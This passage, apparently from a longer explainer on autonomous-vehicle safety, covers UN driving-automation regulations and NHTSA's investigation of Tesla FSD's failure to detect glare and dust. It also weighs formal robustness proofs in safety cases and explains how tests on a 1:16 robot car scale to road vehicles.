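Two newer UN regulations cover more capable systems. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, during which the driver may look away. When such a system nears its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and it stops the car if the driver does not respond. UN members have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that requires a safety case. These regulations apply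 in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates suspected defects afterwards.

### What US investigators found in glare and dust

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has spent two years investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) behaves when visibility is poor for its cameras. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it.

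NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's cars have a run-time monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

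Tesla started work on an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

These findings do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far the cars drove in glare or dust. It also has not published how often drivers crash in the same conditions without assistance. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

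In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. On 2 July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction that has come into view, then to alert the driver, and then to switch off. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The case was still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that it covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

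The builder of a small robot can answer the same timing questions in an afternoon by recording how a monitor responds to a lamp. The Duckiebot whose alarm came after the impact had a fault similar to the one NHTSA suspects, though the cause may differ.

### Whether proofs belong in the argument

Ghalan and colleagues argue that a formal bound can be part of a safety case but cannot replace one. A proof covers conditions between the tested ones, and an outside assessor with access to the weights can repeat it without driving the car. Each of their bounds took a few minutes to compute on one graphics processor.

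The opposing view is that proofs cover too little to matter. The certified set may leave out the reflection or shadow that causes the accident, and readers who see "certified" may trust the robot more than the evidence justifies. In the US crashes where FSD failed to detect the vehicle ahead, even a proof that glare hardly changes the car's steering would not have helped, because the car needed to brake.

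Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends on how the safety case uses the proof. For the cart, the bound covers every setting of a particular set of lamps, which the builder can measure and control. It therefore supports the sub-claim that dimming those lamps will not push the steering beyond its tolerance at the photographed positions, but it would be misleading as evidence that the cart is safe in all lighting. A simple check is whether people would still be protected without the proof. With the cart they would be, because the scanner does not depend on it.

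A failed proof can be more useful than a successful one if it comes with a counterexample, because the builder then knows which lamp setting and part of the track to test next.

### From a small robot to a car

Tests on a small robot can show that a failure mechanism exists, for example that a network follows a shadow edge or that a monitor's alarm arrives late. Engineers can then look for the same fault in a car. Small robots are also a cheap way to find mistakes in a test procedure or verification program before anyone uses it on a larger vehicle.

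Failure rates measured on a taped track do not carry over to a street. Ghalan and colleagues found that results did not transfer even between two roads in one simulator, with the same car and the same four conditions. The tightest bends had radii of 22 to 27 m on the arterial road and 45 to 63 m on the highway. They ruled out network size and image resolution as causes, which left the road itself, but with only two roads they could not tell which feature of it mattered. Moving from a taped track to a street changes far more than switching between those two roads did.

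Showing that a car is safe also takes far more driving than the cart's 299 laps, which add up to 18 km. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, where one fatal crash occurs every 662 million km, showing that a car improves on that rate would take about 6.6 billion km of testing. Showing that it is no worse would take about 2 billion km without a fatal crash.

Speed and delay also need converting. The 1:16 car has a sideways acceleration of 3.3 m/s² when it takes a bend of 60 cm radius at 1.4 m/s. To keep that acceleration the same when the radius is multiplied by 16, the speed should be multiplied by only 4, the square root of 16. The small car then corresponds to a road car taking a bend of 9.6 m radius at 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. Multiplying the speed by 16 as well would give 22 m/s and a sideways acceleration of more than five times gravity, which no ordinary car could manage. Delays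 are also multiplied by 4, so the 59.5-millisecond delay that Couto and colleagues measured is equivalent to about 0.24 seconds on the road car. A lap at 1.4 m/s is therefore a demanding test of delay, but it represents only slow driving.

Weather is harder to scale. Three metres of track represent 48 m of road, so fog would have to be 16 times as dense to hide the same part of the scene. But the sun is just as bright for a small robot as for a car, so an outdoor test with the car's own camera and exposure settings can show when glare hides the markings. That would be useful evidence about the camera, though steering, braking and warnings would still need testing on the car itself.
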